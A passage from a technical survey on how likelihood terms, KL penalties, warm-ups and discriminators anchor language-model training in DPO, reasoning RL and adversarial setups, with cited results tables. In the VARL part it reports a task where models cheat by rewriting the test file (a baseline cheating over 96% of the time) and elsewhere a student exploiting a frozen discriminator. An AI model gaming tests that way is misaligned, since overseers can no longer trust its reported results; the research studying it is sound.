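The loss improves at every step, although a soon becomes rarer and the policy eventually produces mostly c. At w = −3, the policy's KL distance from the reference policy is about 1.5 nats. In RLHF, the policy would sample c, and the KL term would penalize this distance. DPO has a KL penalty only in its derivation, and its loss is computed only on the answers in the dataset, so it does not penalize the rise in c's probability. Online DPO, which *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also examines, draws new pairs from the current policy and ranks the answers with a reward model, so c would eventually appear in a pair.

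A simpler remedy is to add the negative log-likelihood of the preferred answer, −log π(a), to the loss. Liu and colleagues explain why adjusting β can't replace this term. For each pair, the DPO gradient is a positive number times (∇ log π(a) − ∇ log π(b)), and β affects only that number. The likelihood term adds more of ∇ log π(a), which changes the direction of the update. In the example, with β = 0.1 and a likelihood term of weight 0.1, w settles near −1.8 and a keeps about 40%, whereas with DPO alone a would eventually vanish.

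*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) tested the likelihood term on mathematics problems. In each of several rounds, the model writes solutions and then trains on pairs of a correct and an incorrect one. Under plain DPO, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell during training, and it fell even more when the model had first learned them by supervised training. With the likelihood term, it rose, and the model was also more accurate. Likelihood training beforehand was thus no substitute for a likelihood term during preference training, much as pretraining alone did not keep a language GAN's generator near real text. Over all rounds, the whole method, not the likelihood term alone, raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 55.6% to 81.6%.

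Supervised training alone, by contrast, raised the probability of the incorrect solutions almost as much as that of the correct ones, presumably because the two look so similar. The preference loss separates them, and the likelihood term keeps the correct solutions probable.

But a falling probability isn't always harmful. *AIPO* (2024) trained chat models with a variant of DPO that made both preferred and rejected answers less likely, yet performance improved. An open-ended question has many good answers, so the lost probability may go to answers better than the preferred one. The method still adds a likelihood term, averaged over the answer's length, because rapid changes in the policy's output might be unstable.

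### A likelihood term derived from the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues also derive the likelihood term from a theory of over-optimisation. Preference data contain little information about answers like c, so many reward models fit the data equally well, and some of them wrongly give c a high score. They look for the policy that does best under a pessimistic reward model, which must fit the preferences reasonably well but otherwise gives the policy as little reward as possible relative to a baseline, such as the preferred answers in the data. A policy that relies on c does badly because the pessimistic model can give c a low score and still fit the data.

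This is a problem with two levels, a best policy against a worst reward model. Under suitable conditions, the order of the levels can be reversed, so that the policy responds to a given reward model. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the closed form gives the best response, whose value is β log Z. Subtracting the reward of a baseline answer x gives

β log Z − R(x) = −β log [π(x) / π_ref(x)]

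The reference probability doesn't change during training, so the remaining term is β times the ordinary MLE loss on the baseline answers. Adding the fit to the preferences gives the DPO loss plus a likelihood term of weight ηβ, where η sets the strength of the pessimism. The KL penalty makes this step possible, so in this theory the likelihood term follows from combining the penalty with pessimism. If the baseline answers come from the initial model, the term amounts to a forward-KL penalty towards the reference policy.

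The main theorem compares the learned policy with any other policy that the data cover well. With high probability, the learned policy's average true reward falls short of the other's by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs. Four times as much data therefore halves the bound. The bound also grows with the other policy's KL distance from the reference policy. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

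- people's choices follow the formula with σ, for some true reward between 0 and R
- the true reward is among the reward models under consideration, and these are not too numerous or complex
- a reward model that misjudges the other policy's answers must also make errors on the answers in the dataset

The third assumption limits what the theorem guarantees. In the example, the data cover a policy that always writes a, so with enough data the learned policy can't do much worse than that. If c were an excellent answer, the theorem wouldn't guarantee that training finds it. Reversing the two levels also requires conditions on the set of reward models, which hold for linear models, for instance. The bound contains the factor (1 + eᴿ)², which is about 22,000 for R = 5, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size. It also applies to the exact optimum, which gradient training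 of a neural network may not reach.

In experiments on two series of chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues set η to 0.005. By their formula, the likelihood gradient then starts at about a hundredth the size of the DPO gradient, though its share grows as the model learns to separate the pairs. Adding the likelihood term still kept the preferred answers notably more probable than DPO alone did. The effect on quality was smaller. On 150 prompts per series, GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for one series and 54% for the other. Chance could explain either result, but the new method also did slightly better on two public chat benchmarks in both series.

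### Expert solutions in reasoning training

Many recent methods for training reasoning models also mix likelihood and reward, but mostly to teach the policy something new. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes eight answers, all eight are wrong in 92% of cases, which leaves GRPO without a reward signal. A stronger model's solution to the same problem gives the policy something to learn from. Several methods combine such expert solutions with reinforcement learning in a single stage:

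- LUFFY places expert solutions in the same group as the policy's own answers.
- ReLIFT alternates between the two kinds of training and uses supervised updates for problems that the policy can't solve.
- SRFT adds the two losses in every batch, with weights that depend on the policy's entropy.
- Prefix-RFT has the policy complete the beginning of an expert solution, as MIXER did with reference translations.

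The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formulas of several others. HPT switches between the losses according to P, the share of the policy's answers that are correct:

L = L_SFT if P ≤ γ, and L = L_RL if P > γ

Here L_SFT is the MLE loss on expert solutions, and γ is a threshold. With γ = 0, the policy learns from the expert solution only if all its own answers fail. This is a remedy for signal loss, like the score-weighted teacher forcing that Li, Monroe and colleagues proposed for their chatbot.

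LESE, another method in the survey, changes the balance gradually. Its reinforcement loss has a weight of zero when the share of successful answers is below a threshold. Above the threshold, the weight grows with that share and with the spread of rewards in the group. If all the rewards are equal, the weight is also zero and the policy learns only from the expert, even when it has solved the problem every time.

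CHORD uses both losses at once:

L = (1 − μ) L_GRPO + μ L_SFT-φ

The second loss is MLE with each expert token weighted by φ = p(1 − p), where p is the policy's current probability for that token. The weight is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 50%, but only about 0.01 at 99% and 0.001 at 0.1%. CHORD therefore learns little from tokens to which the policy assigns a very high or very low probability. This disturbs the policy less than plain MLE, which weights all tokens equally, but it makes CHORD slow to teach steps that the policy would almost never take.

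LUFFY uses a similar compromise. It replaces the token's probability π in the objective with π/(π + λ), which gives the log-probability gradient a weight of λπ/(π + λ)². If λ is 0.1, for example, this weight is highest for a token with a probability of 10%, and a token with a probability of 0.1% has a weight of 0.01, about ten times its weight in CHORD.

Many of these methods reported better results than the standard pipeline of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs had weakened the baselines. The main bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch was split into parts, only the gradient of the first part reached the optimiser. A second bug gave the wrong weight to answers of different lengths. Fixing both raised the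 supervised baseline from 48.3 to 54.0 on six benchmarks. SRFT's baseline was instead weakened by a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers.

They then compared the corrected pipeline with five mixed methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extensive mathematical pretraining, and on the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B. They reran LUFFY and ReLIFT, and took the results for the other mixed methods from the original papers.

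| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

The gap is largest for Llama, which could solve few of the problems at the start. After supervised training, it earned about 60% of the possible reward from the first reinforcement step, while LUFFY and ReLIFT stayed below 30% for all 500 steps. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning seems to work better than doing both at once. With only 50 reinforcement steps, the two-stage pipeline still averaged 55.6 on mathematics with Qwen and took about half as much computation as LUFFY.

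Limozin and colleagues note that their results don't rule out mixed training as a later stage, after proper supervised training, which none of the five papers tried. The reruns of LUFFY and ReLIFT used a single random seed each. The comparison is also between whole methods, and doesn't remove the supervised updates from any mixed method to measure their contribution. In related ablations in the HPT paper, plain supervised training on expert solutions worked at least as well as rewarding those solutions and learning from them by reinforcement.

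*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also favours two stages. It changes the supervised stage so that the model's outputs stay more varied, which leaves more to explore during reinforcement learning. This raised the two-stage pipeline's final score from 53.7% to 58.7%, above the single-stage methods in the same comparison.

### When the two terms pull in opposite directions

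In PPO-ptx, the likelihood term uses text that the model could already predict, so it helps keep the policy close to the starting model. The stored correct answers in the forward-KL method of Li, Zhou and colleagues have the same effect, as do the model-generated preferred solutions in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. By contrast, training on expert solutions to problems that the policy can't solve moves it away from the starting model.

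A KL penalty then works against the likelihood term. Suppose the reference policy gives an expert solution a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the policy learns to write it 10% of the time while otherwise copying the reference policy. The KL divergence is about 9.7 nats. If the solution earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward rises by 0.1. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.97, almost ten times the gain, so reinforcement learning would undo what the supervised updates had taught. At β = 0.001, the penalty is only about 0.01.

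*Learning What to Learn* (2026) uses this smaller value. It trains small models in repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning, to acquire new skills, and GRPO, to consolidate them. GRPO keeps a reverse-KL penalty towards a reference policy, but a penalty this weak can only slow the policy's movement and hardly limits where it ends up. The formulas for CHORD, HPT and LESE work with or without a KL penalty inside the reinforcement loss.

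When the likelihood term does the teaching, it may itself need an anchor. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a supervised loss with a reverse-KL penalty to control drift, and tries coefficients from 0.03 to 1:

L = −log π(x) + β KL(π || π_ref)

Limozin and colleagues describe MIFO, a method that alternates reinforcement learning with supervised training on difficult questions. During the supervised phases, MIFO freezes the weights that matter most for what the model learned by reinforcement, so that the likelihood updates don't erase that learning.

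## Anchors in adversarial training of pretrained language models

The generators in early language GANs learned language almost entirely from one small dataset, mostly by MLE. A pretrained language model writes fluent text before adversarial training begins, so it might not need the older safeguards. Several teams have trained such models against a discriminator, and some removed one anchor at a time to test its effect.

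### TextGAIL and ColdGANs

In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2021) used pretrained GPT-2 as the generator and pretrained RoBERTa as the discriminator. They first trained the generator by MLE on part of the task data. The discriminator then compared a human text with a generated one to predict which was real, and PPO updated the generator using the discriminator's scores.

To keep this stable, they added human texts to the batches the generator learned from. These made up 30% of a batch at first, and their share then fell linearly. Each human text got a fixed reward of 2, whatever the discriminator's score. Li, Monroe and colleagues had done much the same for their chatbot, with a reward of 1. At the start of an update, the gradient for a human text is twice its MLE gradient, so the equivalent λ in the weighted-sum loss begins at 0.3 × 2 / 0.7, or about 0.86. PPO limits these updates more than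 ordinary MLE does, because a human text stops contributing once an update has raised its probability by a set factor.

Removing the human texts from TextGAIL raised perplexity from 14.85 to 132.63 on a task that asks for a sentence containing three given words. Replacing PPO with a plain policy gradient also raised perplexity, to 111.08, and that run diverged. A pretrained model with an MLE warm-up therefore still needed both continued likelihood training and a limit on the size of each update. On two tasks with a prompt, human judges preferred the full method to a GPT-2 model trained by MLE (60% to 35% and 61% to 23%), but they had no clear preference on two tasks without a prompt.

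Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, restricted the generator's sampling instead. They noticed that a discriminator is reliable only on the kind of samples it was trained on. One trained on samples at temperature 1 gave the generator's most likely texts an average score of 0.76, hardly below the 0.79 it gave to human texts. Many applications output these most likely texts, so the reward needs to be accurate on them. They therefore trained the generator and the discriminator on samples drawn at low temperature, in one variant mixed with nucleus sampling, which leaves out unlikely tokens.

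Weights in the gradient correct for the altered sampling. If the generator gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 draws them about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time, and weights of 0.77, 1.53 and 4.6 restore the original proportions. For a given discriminator, the expected update is the same as with ordinary sampling, but the generator rarely trains on strange texts. Low-temperature sampling therefore restricts exploration without holding the generator near any fixed distribution. It also depends on the generator's likely texts already being good, and Scialom and colleagues say the method needs a good enough starting point.

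### A discriminator between student and teacher

More recent systems use larger models and drop the likelihood updates once adversarial training begins. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The teacher's answers are available but its probabilities are not, and the usual method in that case is MLE on the answers. The paper's alternative, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), treats the student as a generator and trains a discriminator to tell the student's answers from the teacher's.

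The discriminator gives every answer a score D. For a teacher's answer t and a student's answer s to the same prompt, the two models play a game over

V = average of −log σ( D(t) − D(s) )

Training adjusts the discriminator to lower V and the student to raise it. The formula inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice, which DPO also assumes for human preferences. In practice the student just maximises D(s), using GRPO with eight answers per prompt.

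The ideal discriminator for this game has a familiar form. Let p be the teacher's distribution and π the student's. If one of two answers, a and b, came from each model, the odds that a is the teacher's are p(a)π(b) / (p(b)π(a)). The pairwise loss is smallest when D(a) − D(b) equals the logarithm of these odds, which gives

D(x) = log [p(x) / π(x)] + constant

The constant can differ between prompts, but it drops out when GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. This leaves the log-odds of an ordinary ideal discriminator, so the student minimises the reverse KL to the teacher. (GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, which changes the size of the steps.) This account fits a toy experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which a student that could only form a single bell curve imitated a teacher with several humps. The student trained with GAD concentrated on humps it could reach, while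 the one trained with MLE spread over all of them.

GAD also has an ordinary KL penalty inside GRPO, with a coefficient of 0.001. Ye and colleagues leave the penalty out of their formulas and test no other coefficient. A penalty this small can do little to keep the student close to the reference model, so most of the restraint has to come from the discriminator.

The main experiments used 200,000 chat prompts with answers from GPT-5-Chat. In a joint warm-up lasting one epoch, the student was trained on the teacher's answers by MLE and the discriminator was trained on pairs of answers. Two epochs of adversarial training followed. Graded by GPT-4o, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after MLE alone and 52.1 after GAD, compared with 51.7 for the teacher. GAD's answers were about a third longer than the teacher's, which may have raised their scores, but human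 judges also preferred them to the MLE model's in most comparisons.

### What the warm-up ablation isolates

Ye and colleagues removed each half of the warm-up in turn, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The second column shows the average across three test sets from outside the training data.

| Training | Chat test set | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| MLE only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
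| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without generator warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without its MLE warm-up, the student scored 1.1 points lower on chat and only 0.3 lower elsewhere, and it still beat MLE alone. Likelihood training on the teacher's answers was therefore helpful but not necessary for a model that could already hold a conversation. Removing the discriminator's warm-up hurt more, leaving the student slightly worse than MLE alone. The discriminator's scoring layer started untrained, so without a warm-up its early rewards were probably close to arbitrary.

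The two runs separate the effects of generator and discriminator warm-up less cleanly than the table suggests. In the run without generator warm-up, both models started from the plain Qwen model, so the discriminator seems to have missed its warm-up too. If so, that run paired two models without warm-up (49.7), while the other paired a warmed-up generator with a discriminator that had no warm-up (49.0). The difference would then be better evidence about the balance between the two models than about the effect of either warm-up. A full test would also include a warmed-up discriminator and a generator without warm-up.

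Other runs also indicate that balance matters. Giving a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its chat score from 48.9 to 47.8, and a 7-billion-parameter student gained nothing from a 14-billion-parameter one. Replacing the pairwise loss with the usual real-or-fake classification lowered the smaller student's score by a point. The ideal discriminator gives the same log-ratio under both losses, so that difference must come from how actual discriminators learn.

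Signal loss also works differently in GAD. SeqGAN's scores lie between 0 and 1 and can all fall towards zero, whereas GAD's scores are unbounded and GRPO divides them by their spread. Two answers that score −5.00 and −5.01 get normalised rewards of +1 and −1. The update therefore keeps its full strength when the discriminator rejects every answer, but it may follow meaningless differences. Training the discriminator won't necessarily make these differences more meaningful, because a pair in which the teacher's answer already scores 5 points higher than the student's contributes less than 1% of the maximum gradient.

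Ye and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator. They trained the student by MLE for one epoch, trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs, and then used that discriminator as a fixed reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. MLE pretraining did not prevent this over-optimisation, which is expected from a frozen reward. When the discriminator was trained alongside the student, no such exploit appeared over thousands of steps.

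### An adversarial stage for models that read images

*Beyond SFT-to-RL* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted GAD to models that answer questions about images. Its pipeline, PRISM, starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1.37 million example solutions, followed by 500 steps of adversarial training and then GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The discriminator compares the model's solutions with those of Gemini 3 Flash, and separately scores the description of the image and the reasoning.

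Wang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in the adversarial stage. They believe that SFT pulls the model away from its own strengths without bringing it all the way to the example solutions. The adversarial stage is meant to repair this, and a penalty for leaving the SFT model would hinder that repair. The argument makes sense, but they report no run with the penalty. The implicit anchor of early language GANs is also still present, because 500 steps of an Adam-type optimiser at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ move each weight by roughly 0.0005 at most.

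The SFT stage proved essential. These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks for a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.7 |
| GRPO | 63.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 61.8 |
| SFT, adversarial stage, then GRPO | 66.2 |
| Adversarial stage, then GRPO | 49.4 |
| SFT, then both rewards at once | 61.4 |

The adversarial stage added 4.4 points after SFT. Without SFT, it left the model 14.4 points worse than GRPO alone. A lack of knowledge from the example solutions can't explain this failure, because GRPO alone didn't use them either. Wang and colleagues report that the discriminator could trivially separate the two kinds of solution and that the model drifted into degenerate output. Training on 107,000 examples, about 8% of the total, was enough to avoid this, and the pipeline reached 62.5.

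This loss is much larger than GAD's without its generator warm-up. GAD's student may have started closer to its target, because it only had to change how it answered chat prompts, while PRISM's model had to match detailed image descriptions and step-by-step reasoning in a fixed format. PRISM also warm-started its discriminator, on pairs of descriptions and pairs of reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues don't report a run without this warm start, so their ablation tests only the preparation of the generator and doesn't show how much of the failure came from a mismatch between the generator and the discriminator.

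In early language GANs, the generator's entropy fell as soon as adversarial training began. In PRISM, the entropy of the model's final answers rose from 0.438 after SFT to 0.491 after the adversarial stage. The share of problems with both correct and incorrect attempts also rose, from 64% to 75%, which gives GRPO more to learn from. SFT had lowered both figures, so here the likelihood stage reduced diversity and the discriminator restored it. Most of these comparisons come from single runs.

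### A discriminator alongside a correctness check

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) made it work to reward both correctness and resemblance to the demonstrations, a combination that did poorly in PRISM, by multiplying the two rewards. In its method, VARL, an incorrect answer gets a reward of zero, and a correct one gets D, the discriminator's estimate of how likely it is that the answer came from the demonstrations. The discriminator trains only on correct answers, so it can't use mistakes to tell the model's answers from the demonstrations.

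Rewarding correct answers with D rather than its log-odds matters because log-odds can be negative. A correct answer with D = 0.2 has log-odds of −1.39, which is worse than the zero that a wrong answer earns, so the model would learn to give wrong answers. With D itself, the correct answer earns 0.2. However, the discriminator's part of the reward then no longer corresponds to a reverse KL. It corresponds to the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is related but bounded. When the model's correct answers match the demonstrations, D is ½ everywhere, and the model can earn more only by being correct more often.

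Damani and colleagues tested three tasks with different anchors:

- For fixing bugs in programs, the generator started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model with no SFT on the task, because the human fixes came without reasoning. There was no KL penalty. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones.
- For writing stories, it started from a Llama model after SFT on human stories, with a KL coefficient of 0.001, because Llama models trained unstably without one. The share of comparisons won against human stories rose from 2% to 22%.
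- For an arithmetic task in which the model can cheat by rewriting the test file, it started from a small Qwen model after SFT, and the main runs had no KL penalty. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with very little cheating.

The discriminator was trained alone for 20 steps before the generator's training began. After that, it was updated only while its accuracy was below 80%, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the generator. Half of the generated examples it trained on were sampled from the whole training history, so that it wouldn't forget old exploits. Damani and colleagues present these as measures for stability and report no run without them. They did test a discriminator that was given whole stories instead of short summaries of plot, style and tone. It relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories fluctuated widely during training.

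They also compared the discriminator with a KL penalty as a way to keep the model close to the demonstrations. The KL baseline was SFT followed by reinforcement learning on correctness, with penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. On stories, the strongest penalty limited the win rate, and the stories were still less like human ones than VARL's. On the arithmetic task, the baseline cheated more than 96% of the time at every coefficient, compared with 1% for VARL.

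Damani and colleagues explain this by saying that KL works on single tokens, while cheating is a property of the whole answer. But the token terms add up to the log-ratio for the whole answer, so this can't be the full reason. A simpler explanation is that the penalty is too small. About 10% of the demonstrations contain cheating. If the SFT model cheats equally often, a policy that always cheats in the same ways has a KL divergence from it of only log 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.01, that gives a penalty of 0.023. Even if the SFT model cheated just 1% of the time, the penalty would be 0.046, while cheating can raise the average reward by up to 0.8. The test covers weak penalties and a reference policy that already contains the exploit, and a KL penalty should be expected to fail under those conditions.

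The discriminator's scores depend on how common cheating is in the model's answers relative to the demonstrations. Suppose 90% of the model's passing answers cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations. An ideal discriminator gives cheating answers a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.1, and honest ones 0.9, so honest answers score nine times as high. In training, cheating spread briefly around step 30 and then fell back. However, the same formula gives cheating answers the higher score whenever cheating is rarer than in the demonstrations, so the ideal end point is a cheating rate of 10% among passing answers. The measured rate of 1% is lower than this, which may be partly due to a lagging discriminator or the length of the run.

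### Discriminators for reasoning

Other work since late 2025 differs mainly in what the discriminator learns to detect. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) keeps the GAN setup for tasks that have expert answers but no automatic way to check a model's answers. A critic learns to distinguish the policy's answers from the expert's, and reinforcement learning trains both the policy and the critic to reason before they respond.

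*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that labelling all expert solutions as good and all of the policy's as bad teaches the discriminator to recognise style. Its method builds on AIRL but labels the policy's solutions by whether their final answer agrees with the expert's. It also inserts errors into expert solutions and labels these as bad, so that an expert's style is no longer a sign of quality. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), the discriminator judges whether each part of the reasoning is sound, and the policy is also rewarded for correct final answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7.3 points higher on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, than a strong reinforcement learning baseline.

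The discriminator's ability to act as an anchor also depends on its labels. When the labels record who wrote a text, a policy's score will fall if it produces one kind of correct solution too often. A discriminator that learns only whether solutions are correct is not trained to penalize this. It behaves more like a reward model that is updated as the policy changes, so something else has to preserve variety.

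### Anchors by system

The table covers the five systems whose anchors this section has described. "Updates" means likelihood updates during adversarial training.

| System | Discriminator compares | Generator starts from | Updates | KL penalty | Effect of removing an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGAIL | Human and generated text, in pairs | GPT-2 after MLE on the task | Human texts at a fixed reward, from 30% of the batch downwards | Not reported; PPO limits each step | Without human texts, perplexity rises from 14.85 to 132.63 |
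| ColdGANs | Human text and low-temperature samples | Pretrained T5 | None in the objective | None in the objective | The ablations concern replay and weight clipping, not anchors |
| GAD | Teacher's and student's answers, in pairs | Chat model after one epoch of MLE | None | 0.001 | Without MLE warm-up, 50.8 falls to 49.7; KL not reported |
| PRISM | Gemini's and the model's solutions, in two parts | Image model after SFT | None | Zero | Without SFT, 66.2 falls to 49.4 |
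| VARL | Demonstrations and correct model answers | Instruction-tuned model for bugs, SFT model otherwise | None | 0.001 for stories, none in the main runs for bugs and arithmetic | Llama unstable without KL, no figures; SFT start not reported |

TextGAIL is the only one of the five systems with continued likelihood updates, and no experiment shows why the later ones work without them. Larger models, better-matched discriminators and GRPO's comparison of several answers to one prompt could all be reasons. Large batches, which helped ScratchGAN, can't be the whole explanation, since PRISM's adversarial stage learns from only 64 answers per step. The KL penalty is the least tested of the anchors. None of the three recent papers reports results for one adversarial method at several KL coefficients, so the evidence that a discriminator can replace the penalty comes from runs that already had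 a tiny penalty or none.
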